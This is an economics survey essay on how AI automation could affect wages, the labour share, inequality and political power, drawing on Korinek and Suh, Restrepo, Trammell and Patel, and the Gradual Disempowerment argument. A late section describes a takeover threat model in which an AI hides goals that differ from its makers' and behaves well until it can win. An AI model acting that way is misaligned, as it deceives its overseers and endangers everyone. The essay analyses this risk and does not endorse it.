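*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the census had added since 1940. Census staff use an index of titles to sort the job descriptions people write on their forms. When staff keep finding a description that fits no title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and in 1910 each wrote "Inventor, aeroplane".

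The 60 percent figure is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. They checked this against the 1940 census, which preserves people's own answers. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number rose less than they had assumed. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. The index didn't add "Sommelier" until 2010, although people were paid to recommend wine long before then.

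Autor and colleagues also compared the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, such as a patent for automatic mail processing, which resembles a mail handler's tasks. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, such as a patent for strengthening fingernails, which resembles a nail technician's service. Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment, while automation reduced employment and created no new titles. This gives little support to the common claim that automation creates its own replacement jobs. Automation's harm to demand for workers also seems to have grown since 1980, while augmentation's benefit has not, though Autor and colleagues consider their measures too rough to be sure.

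*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models how automation and the creation of new tasks could stay in balance. Machines take over older tasks while inventors add new, more complex ones in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that their disadvantage against machines is smallest or their lead is largest. Automation lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and new tasks raise it. The process can correct itself because, when automation makes labour cheaper, inventors gain less from replacing workers and more from creating new tasks for them. But if machines are cheap enough compared with wages, the model ends with every task automated.

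The hope that human work won't run out depends on people having an advantage over machines when each new task first appears. That was a reasonable assumption when engineers had to design or program a machine for every job.

### Machines that learn the new job first

AI can learn from examples, without anyone writing down the rules, so people may not have long to do a new kind of work before AI can do it too. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give chess as an example. For a while, teams of a person and a computer beat both people and computers playing alone, which gave strong players a new kind of work. Then the computers improved until the teams were obsolete. Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may be happening in customer service.

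Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, object more generally that new jobs only recombine small tasks that people could already do. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants from an AI, writes a request, reads the reply, judges it and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. If machines could do every such task, they could do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

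However, combining the elements can itself be difficult. A machine could have learned all the parts of a new job and still do it badly, as the best models did when Epoch AI gave them its staff's work.

AI research is a useful test because it is a fairly new occupation. "Artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the census index for only 26 years, and Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Researchers still have jobs, but machines have taken on a large part of the occupation well within one working lifetime.

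Autor and Thompson warn against a "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master. They are right that nobody has found a limit. But even an endless supply of new expertise keeps people in work only if they can master it sooner or more cheaply than machines can. Autor and Thompson expect new expertise to appear, but they doubt that it will necessarily come fast enough or benefit displaced workers; few factory workers who lost their jobs to machines, for example, became programmers.

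### The last task

Even if new tasks stopped appearing, people could still be essential as long as machines failed at one necessary task. Economists call such a task a bottleneck.

Imagine that building a house takes 100 different tasks, each an hour's work, and that the builders can't skip any. A crew of 100 people finishes one house an hour. Now machines take over 90 of the tasks and do them for nothing. Each house needs only ten hours of human work, so the same crew finishes ten houses an hour. Once machines do 99 of the tasks, the crew finishes 100. In general,

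output = L / (1 − β)

where L is the amount of labour, measured so that output starts at L, and β is the share of tasks that machines do. Output is twice its starting level at 50 percent automation, ten times at 90 percent, 100 times at 99 percent and 1,000 times at 99.9 percent. Labour stops limiting output only at 100 percent.

Because the machines are free in this example, all the income goes to the crew. Their wages rise a hundredfold as machines take over the first 99 tasks, but once machines take over the last task too, nobody needs the crew. Someone extrapolating from the first 99 tasks would have expected automating the last one to raise wages further.

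The example generously assumes that the builders can't replace the last task with something else, that machines are unlimited, and that everyone in the crew can do whatever work remains. If the last task is structural engineering, and only one or two of the crew can do it, they will become very rich and the other 98 or so will have to find other work.

Autor and Thompson found this kind of difference in real occupations. Over about four decades, software took over the simpler tasks of American accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult ones. The clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent, because fewer people could do what remained. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as working out prices. More people could then do the job, so employment rose 175 percent and wages fell 13 percent. Across 303 occupations between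 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18 percent rise in its wages. A worker can therefore learn more from how automation changes the expertise her job requires than from the share of her tasks that machines can do. But this comparison applies only if some tasks remain, so it can't show whether they will.

### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh drop the assumption that machines are free. In their model, people have to save and invest to build machines, and this matters as much as what the machines can do.

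They break all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, i, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. A frontier, I, rises exponentially over time. Machines or people can do any task below it, equally well, but only people can do the tasks above it. The share of tasks below the frontier is Φ(I). Total output is

Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

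where y(i) is how much of task i gets done and A is overall productivity. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the tasks come in fixed proportions, as in the house. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5 in their main simulations, so a shortage of one task still hurts, but less.

If machines were unlimited, the wage in this model would be A(1−Φ)^(1/(σ−1)). With σ at zero, this is the same as the house formula, and the wage at 90 percent automation would be ten times its starting level. With σ at 0.5 it would be 100 times, because plentiful machine work could partly make up for scarce human work. At full automation the wage would drop straight back to A, which is also what workers would earn if machines could do nothing.

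With a limited number of machines, wages can fall long before that. As the frontier rises, the same workers crowd into fewer tasks, and the same machines have to cover more of them. At first this helps workers, because machines relieve them of tasks on which their time was holding everything up. Eventually there are more than enough people for the remaining human tasks, and the shortage is of machines. Labour stays scarcer than capital only while

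K/L > Φ/(1−Φ)

where K is the quantity of capital (the machines) and L the quantity of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that holds until machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91 percent. Past that point some people have to do work that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a machine would earn.

The fall can be steep. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with that much capital and σ at 0.2, the wage reaches nearly seven times its no-automation level when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. By the time they can do 91 percent, it has lost about 85 percent of its value. The remaining 9 percent of tasks still require people, but so many people are available to do them that this no longer raises their pay.

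Investment has the opposite effect. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, and labour becomes scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on how fast machines learn new tasks relative to how fast people can build machines.

What happens to wages depends first on whether there is a most complex task that people can do. If there is, machines eventually become able to do every human task and wages collapse, however much people save. If complexity has no upper limit, some human tasks always remain, and wages may rise forever. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent. Above 9 percent, investment can't keep up with automation, and above 18 percent, wages collapse even though human tasks never run out.

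The simulations start with machines doing about 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income.

| Scenario | What machines learn | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They grow about 2% a year, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
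| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but an endless tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

"Collapse" here means the wage drops to A, which with these parameter values is about 64 percent below its starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, the wage stays there while output grows 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years. The scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

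For technical difficulty, the bounded version seems more plausible, because a human brain has a finite capacity for computation and so there should be a limit to how complex a task it can do. Korinek and Suh hope, as economists, that parts of writing an economics paper are among the most complex tasks, but admit this might be wishful thinking. An endless supply of human tasks makes more sense as a way to represent laws and preferences that reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh show that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

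Even unlimited tasks may not keep wages rising if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as rare minerals. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource a 10 percent weight in production, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. However, all four scenarios hold productivity (A) constant. If machines also automate research and so raise productivity, the wage that workers fall back to rises too. A 64 percent pay cut is therefore far from a firm prediction, even if machines learn every task.

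### What comparative advantage guarantees

David Ricardo argued two centuries ago that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making every product. Economists commonly apply the same reasoning to people and machines to answer the fear that machines will be better than people at everything.

Suppose a machine can write ten reports or finish one engineering design in an hour, while a person can write one report or finish a hundredth of a design. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to write a report, the machine could finish a tenth of a design and the person only a hundredth. The person should therefore write reports and leave the machine to design. If a design is worth $1,000, each hour she works frees six minutes of machine time worth $100, so an employer could pay her up to $100 an hour.

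By this principle, she still has something useful to do, but the pay may be too low to live on. If engineers double the machine's speed at writing reports and a design is still worth $1,000, an hour of her work saves only $50 of machine time. If they make it a hundred times faster, an hour of her reports saves only $1, and she would do better to switch to design, where an hour saves $10.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) bases a general result about an economy with AGI on this. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any work people do, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

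Machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work the economy can't keep growing without, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people did one of these tasks, the rest of the economy would grow until that task held it back, and automating it would then become worthwhile. People could still do the same work alongside machines, but they would earn no more than the value of the computing needed to replace them. Some supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, may stay entirely human, but only because its wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

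The labour share therefore has a ceiling of

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work and Q is the computing the economy has. When Q is nine times H, workers get at most 10 percent of income, and when it is 99 times H they get at most 1 percent. Since Q keeps growing and H doesn't, the share tends to zero.

That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude, since a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, but it suggests that reaching the limit would require a huge expansion of computing.

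Human work needn't run out in Restrepo's model. Everyone could have a job while nearly all income went to the owners of computing power. So a government that promised its citizens an income once the last job disappeared might never have to pay it.

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. He argues that some of them could always form a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If that were worth more than their work in the wider economy, it would already happen in a competitive market, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high as they would be inside it.

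This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two comparisons have different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing. Korinek and Suh start from an economy that is already 61 percent automated, in which workers earn well above A because machines have made their remaining tasks valuable. After the collapse they earn A, the same as workers in an economy with no automation. So workers could be no worse off than if nobody had ever automated anything, and still be much poorer than they are now. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, similarly object that a gain from no automation to full automation doesn't establish a gain from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo also acknowledges that his zone would need land and energy, and that the AGI economy might outbid it for both.

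How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If a shortage of computing power holds it back, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, he expects the people who do the last essential tasks to earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when an algorithm can do their work.

Thompson and colleagues think the whole transition could be slow because machines often cost more than people, even where they can do the work. They cite an analysis of visual tasks, which found that employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. They also used ARC-AGI-2 to show that some abilities might need vastly more computing, because the best AI score was then 16 percent and the human average was 62. That example is now outdated, since the leading models were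 scoring around 90 percent or higher just over a year later.

### When thinking is cheap and hands are not

Restrepo counts robots as part of the computing supply, but software can spread much faster than anyone can build robots. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, therefore divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs a person or machine on site. Physical work includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as plumbing.

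They assume that each kind needs the other. Better recipes improve dinner, but a restaurant with one cook and one stove can still serve only so many people. The benefit of extra intelligence therefore levels off, or saturates. Kording and Marinescu note that about 60 percent of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic. If AI could do the same share of tasks, and the tasks came in fixed proportions as in the house, free and unlimited AI would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, which is a big gain but far short of an economic explosion.

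Their own model is less rigid. In its baseline version, the stock of AI stays fixed while AI learns to do more and more intelligence tasks. Wages rise because everybody becomes more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months, wages keep rising while intelligence work is being automated and level off sometime after AI has taken over all of it. The faster build-up of AI is better for workers in the model because it makes their physical work more valuable.

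The results depend heavily on whether intelligence can replace physical work. If it can, as when a video lesson is nearly as good as a teacher in the room, wages fall more steeply as automation nears completion, because software competes even for the jobs people have moved to. Further growth in AI could later raise wages without limit in this case, whereas wages level off if intelligence and physical work each require the other.

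In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it also reduces the share of people employed in intelligence work, so statisticians could watch for a fall in that share as a warning sign. If the share weren't falling, there would be less reason to worry, though a fall wouldn't prove that wages were about to drop.

The model is most useful for a period like the one Elon Musk predicts, in which AI can do all digital work but robots lag behind. It is much less reassuring for physical workers in the long run, because if robots become capable and cheap, physical tasks will also fall below Korinek and Suh's automation frontier.

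### Paying for a person

Whether human work would run out may depend more on what people want to buy from one another than on what machines can make. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were in farming, compared with less than 2 percent now. Once food was cheap, people spent their extra income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to cause a similar shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value comes from having a person involved. He includes nurses, teachers and hotel staff as well as artists, and estimates that the sector now employs nearly 50 million Americans.

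He has two kinds of evidence. The first is how spending changes as people get richer. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than three quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He adds that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

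The other evidence is experimental. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21 percent to one made by AI. Imas thinks people see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce, even if only one copy exists.

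This is decent evidence about art but weaker evidence about nursing. Exclusivity usually isn't why patients want a nurse. They may well want a human one, but the experiments on exclusivity don't measure that. The 21 percent figure also shows that scarcity adds some value to a machine's work, and a company can easily limit how many copies it sells.

Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, objects that Imas overlooks new products. In Patel's interview with both men, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell imagines a Mongolian of centuries ago predicting how people would spend their money after a lot of automation. The Mongolian might reason that everyone would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest on singers. People did become far richer, but they spent the money on things no Mongolian had heard of, and singers' share of spending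 is still tiny. Trammell expects the same with AI, though he says it could go either way. Machines would keep inventing things to buy, and human services would make up a shrinking share of spending.

Imas agrees that the labour share could fall, but claims it won't fall to zero, because the desire to have what others can't is hard to satisfy. He also points out that billionaires, who can already buy nearly any machine-made product, spend a lot on handmade clothes and personal service. Trammell replies that today's billionaires can buy only what exists today, so their habits are a poor guide to an economy full of new inventions. Trammell's argument about the long-run labour share seems stronger. But a sector can shrink as a share of a fast-growing economy and still employ many people at good wages, which is closer to what Imas is trying to show.

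Neither of them can settle it with existing data. Imas told Patel that economists don't know how demand for most goods responds to income and prices, and that they barely track which jobs are appearing. He suggests asking people how much more they would pay to keep a person in one part of a service, such as a doctor who explains a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. Economists could start on that now, but Patel pointed out that they can't survey anyone about goods that machines haven't invented yet.

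## Who would hold income and power under full automation

If workers' share of income keeps falling, as Imas and Trammell both think it could, most income will go to whoever owns the machines. How people live will then depend on who controls the machines and who receives their output. Even now, these can be different people. A retired teacher may live on dividends from companies she has no say in, while the manager of her pension fund votes shares worth billions of dollars that belong to other people.

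### Tegmark's twelve futures

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures, including "Zookeeper" and "Enslaved God". The table sorts them by control and income, using the summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017).

| Who is in control | Scenario | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| People | Enslaved God | Whoever the AI's human controllers choose |
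| People | Egalitarian Utopia | Everyone, through a guaranteed income and the abolition of property |
| People and machines, as property owners | Libertarian Utopia | Each owner, according to what they own |
| A superintelligence | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God | People, under strict rules or with the AI in hiding |
| A superintelligence | Zookeeper | The AI, which keeps some people like zoo animals |
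| Machines alone | Conquerors, Descendants | Machines, because no people are left |
| A superintelligence that only prevents rivals | Gatekeeper | Unsettled, though helper robots are plentiful |
| No superintelligence exists | 1984, Reversion, Self-destruction | A surveillance state's subjects, an Amish-style society, or nobody |

The list separates many kinds of machine rule but puts most kinds of human rule under one scenario, Enslaved God. That scenario covers a world where everyone is rich and a world where one family owns the planet, because people control the AI in both. Most later accounts begin with people in control and differ on which people would benefit and for how long.

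### Living on dividends and benefits

The optimists include Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company, Mechanize, wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. Their essay, *Life after work*, ends with a recruitment notice. They expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but they still expect most people to become much richer, because people also receive income from dividends, rent and pensions.

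Their historical example is child labour. Farm families once put children to work from the age of five because they needed the help. When machines made them richer, the families sent their children to school. Governments also became more generous as countries grew richer. In developed countries, public social spending rose from less than 10 percent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first.

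They compare a fully automated future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. In their view, machines would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and everyone would live like a Qatari citizen.

If full automation raises output enough, a government could replace everyone's lost wages with a small share of it. Suppose a country produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. If output rises to 1,000 and wages fall to zero, the government could replace the old wages with 6 percent of output. It could pay three times the old wages with 18 percent, a share that many rich countries already spend on social programmes. Barnett and colleagues consider a tenfold rise in output very conservative, and say it could fund payments of over $150,000 a year to every American adult.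 The United States has about 270 million adults and a current output of about $30 trillion, so those payments would cost roughly 14 percent of the new output.

However, the growth has to come before wages disappear. At the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output takes about 14 years to rise tenfold. If output had only doubled when wages reached zero, replacing them would cost 60 out of 200, or 30 percent of output, on top of existing government spending.

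The calculation also assumes that somebody collects the 6 percent and distributes it. Employers pay wages because they need workers, who can leave or strike. People who live on benefits have no work to withhold, and the owners who pay for the benefits may refuse. Barnett and colleagues reply that the rich have less political influence than people think, because otherwise they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. This is good evidence about the past, but it comes from countries whose governments needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and sometimes soldiers, so it can't show how well voters would do without that leverage.

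Barnett and colleagues' reassurance about people with no capital covers only citizens of high-income democracies. A garment worker in a poor country may own no shares and have no vote in the country where the machines' owners pay tax. If a robot abroad takes over her job, a foreign government collects the 6 percent. Qatar is a less comforting example for her, because migrants produce much of its wealth but are not eligible for most of the benefits.

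### Who owns the machines

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that economic inequality could grow without limit once machines replace labour. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, each extra unit earned less and the workers who used it earned more. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

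Full automation would remove this correction, because capital could produce goods without workers. Suppose two heirs each start with $1 million and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half her income. After 25 years, the first has about $95 million and the second about $11 million. Today the second heir could also get a job, and the first heir's investments would help raise her wages. In a fully automated economy, she could never catch up by working.

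Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

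Trammell and Patel expect something worse, perhaps 0.95, because people hold different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and a cheap house in Kansas City wouldn't be useful for a robot factory. Company shares should do much better, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

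The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour that imported machines could make more productive. If machines no longer need workers, countries' incomes per person will stay roughly proportional to the capital they start with. Minerals and oil wouldn't close the gap, since natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

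Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive global tax on capital. It would have to be global because investors can move their money to wherever taxes are lowest, and robot factories wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers. Higher returns would also let investors shift their wealth faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts her returns from both into the one with lower taxes. At 5 percent interest, she needs nearly a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At 100 percent, she needs less than a year.

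In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) separates the two main claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first could be true without the second, because a government could, for example, tax what rich people spend and share out the money. Trammell and Patel accept that this would even out incomes after tax, but point out that only redistributing capital would also spread the power that comes with owning it.

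In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated, some of them absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that human owners can keep their property. A commenter on their essay doubted this, because he expected AI systems to understand new forms of capital better than people do and the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. That would turn Enslaved God, with a few very rich masters, into a version of Libertarian Utopia in which machines gradually acquire everything.

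Extreme inequality is also compatible with rising incomes for the poor. If a country's output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the poorer half's share falls from 20 percent to 3 percent, that half's income still rises from 20 to 30. Barnett and colleagues could be right that most people would be richer, even if Trammell and Patel are right about inequality. But the poorer half would be in a weak position if it received its 3 percent only because the owners of the other 97 percent allowed it.

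### Why a government would keep paying

The essay series The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, argues that governments and companies have two reasons to look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever is in charge by voting or revolting. If AI does all the work, the first reason disappears. The future Drago and Laine describe also begins with people in control of the machines, but those people are the heads of governments and companies, who gain nothing by sharing.

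The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

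Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with resource wealth build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better than either. It saved its oil money in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

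Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI would keep improving, and it could do the work of officials and soldiers as well. Surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless, which would remove the threat of revolt that helped Omanis.

The comparison is weaker for democracies. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the political form of the curse may exist only at certain times and in certain places. The United States and Canada grew into industrial powers partly on resource revenue and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Drago and Laine themselves cite a finding that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political damage when they discovered oil.

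They would treat it as a warning sign if governments came to depend on company taxes as oil states depend on oil. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is their best example of a country that escaped the resource curse, so a rise to 30 percent would be weak evidence of a problem by itself.

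Pensioners are a harder case for Drago and Laine. Rich democracies spend large sums on retired people, whose work brings in almost no tax. Governments that invested only in people who paid them back would have stopped this spending long ago. Drago and Laine's second reason can explain it, because pensioners vote. Whether the curse would affect a democracy then depends on whether votes still count when voters have no other bargaining power.

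Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do damage. A disgruntled worker might, for example, threaten to release a virus. They compare this to people going to the gym to stay fit now that their work no longer keeps them fit. The commenter on their essay made the good objection that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that a government that feared its citizens for this reason would want fewer of them.

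All this is a problem for a government's promise to pay its citizens an income once machines do their jobs. Citizens would have to make the government keep that promise just when they had lost the power to strike. They might do better to insist on owning shares in the machines beforehand, while the government still needs their taxes. A government could confiscate the shares later, but taking away something people own is usually harder than failing to start a payment.

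### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of the machines without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *Gradual Disempowerment* and set out the mechanism in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.
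3. As machines replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where there is already money or power in harming people, as with addictive media, AI pursues it more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. A company that grows rich by automating can lobby for laws that let it automate more.
6. In the end people can't command resources or change what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

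In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so the economy depends on people both as workers and as consumers. A worker who loses her wage also loses most of her influence, as a consumer, over what companies produce.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition pushes companies and countries to take people out of decisions. A company that has people check each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers fears an enemy that has none. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes them even less useful.

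Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now have more artists and a wider audience than ever but little power in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

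They also answer Barnett and colleagues, arguing that redistribution would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one. If the state replaces lost wages, people depend on it for their income, while it no longer depends on them for taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because people would lose their jobs before their votes and might use the years in between to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that slow down fall behind those that don't. This is plausible for automating armies, but less so for care homes.

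Another objection is that people own the machines. As long as the law treats AI as property, an economy that serves machines serves their owners, who can tell them to make something else. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. The second point is speculative, but even if people keep ownership, it may not protect them much. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to end up in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly. A trust that has to reinvest nearly everything would use its machines mainly to build more machines, even with human beneficiaries.

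*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a narrower version of the danger, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford the basics. Reliable payments could prevent that, but they wouldn't restore the influence people had when others needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether that influence is declining by measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised.

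### Takeover by a few people, or by the machines

Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or join it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this possibility keeps governments from badly mistreating their own forces or the people those forces come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this restraint, and Trammell and Patel worry about a robotic military that obeys a small elite with no popular support. Such a takeover would require automating only the police and army, so it could happen while most people still had jobs. The new rulers could be as generous as Oman's or as greedy as Equatorial Guinea's. A takeover would be harder if several independent institutions had to agree before the machines used force.

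The machines might also seize control. In the usual version of this fear, an AI whose goals differ from its makers' behaves well until it is strong enough to win, and then acts suddenly. Ownership would no longer matter, because shares in a company are worthless once its machines stop obeying it. What people received would depend on what the AI wanted, as in Conquerors and Zookeeper. Full automation would remove an obstacle to a takeover, though it wouldn't give an AI a motive for one. Machines that are self-sufficient in Cotra's sense wouldn't need people to keep them running.

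### What economists and forecasters expect

Most surveys cover something milder than full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, finishing in February 2026, and also questioned 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent.

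The table gives the median forecasts for the United States in 2050.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | AI experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
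| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the rapid scenario, where machines outdo people at most tasks, economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050, and AI experts expected only 8 percent. Economists thought that companies would adopt AI slowly, that the population would age, and that shortages of energy and chips would hold back growth. At 3.5 percent a year, output would take about 67 years to rise tenfold, so these economists expected far slower growth than Barnett and colleagues rely on.

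The forecasts suggest that the gains would be uneven. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast is that the economy more than doubles by 2050 but the median household's income rises by only about 24 percent. These forecasts are also very uncertain. When the institute combined the economists' forecasts for this scenario, they implied about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050.

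The economists answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the 14 percent they gave the rapid scenario may now be too low. But that scenario also requires very capable robots, and mathematical proofs are poor evidence of progress in robotics.

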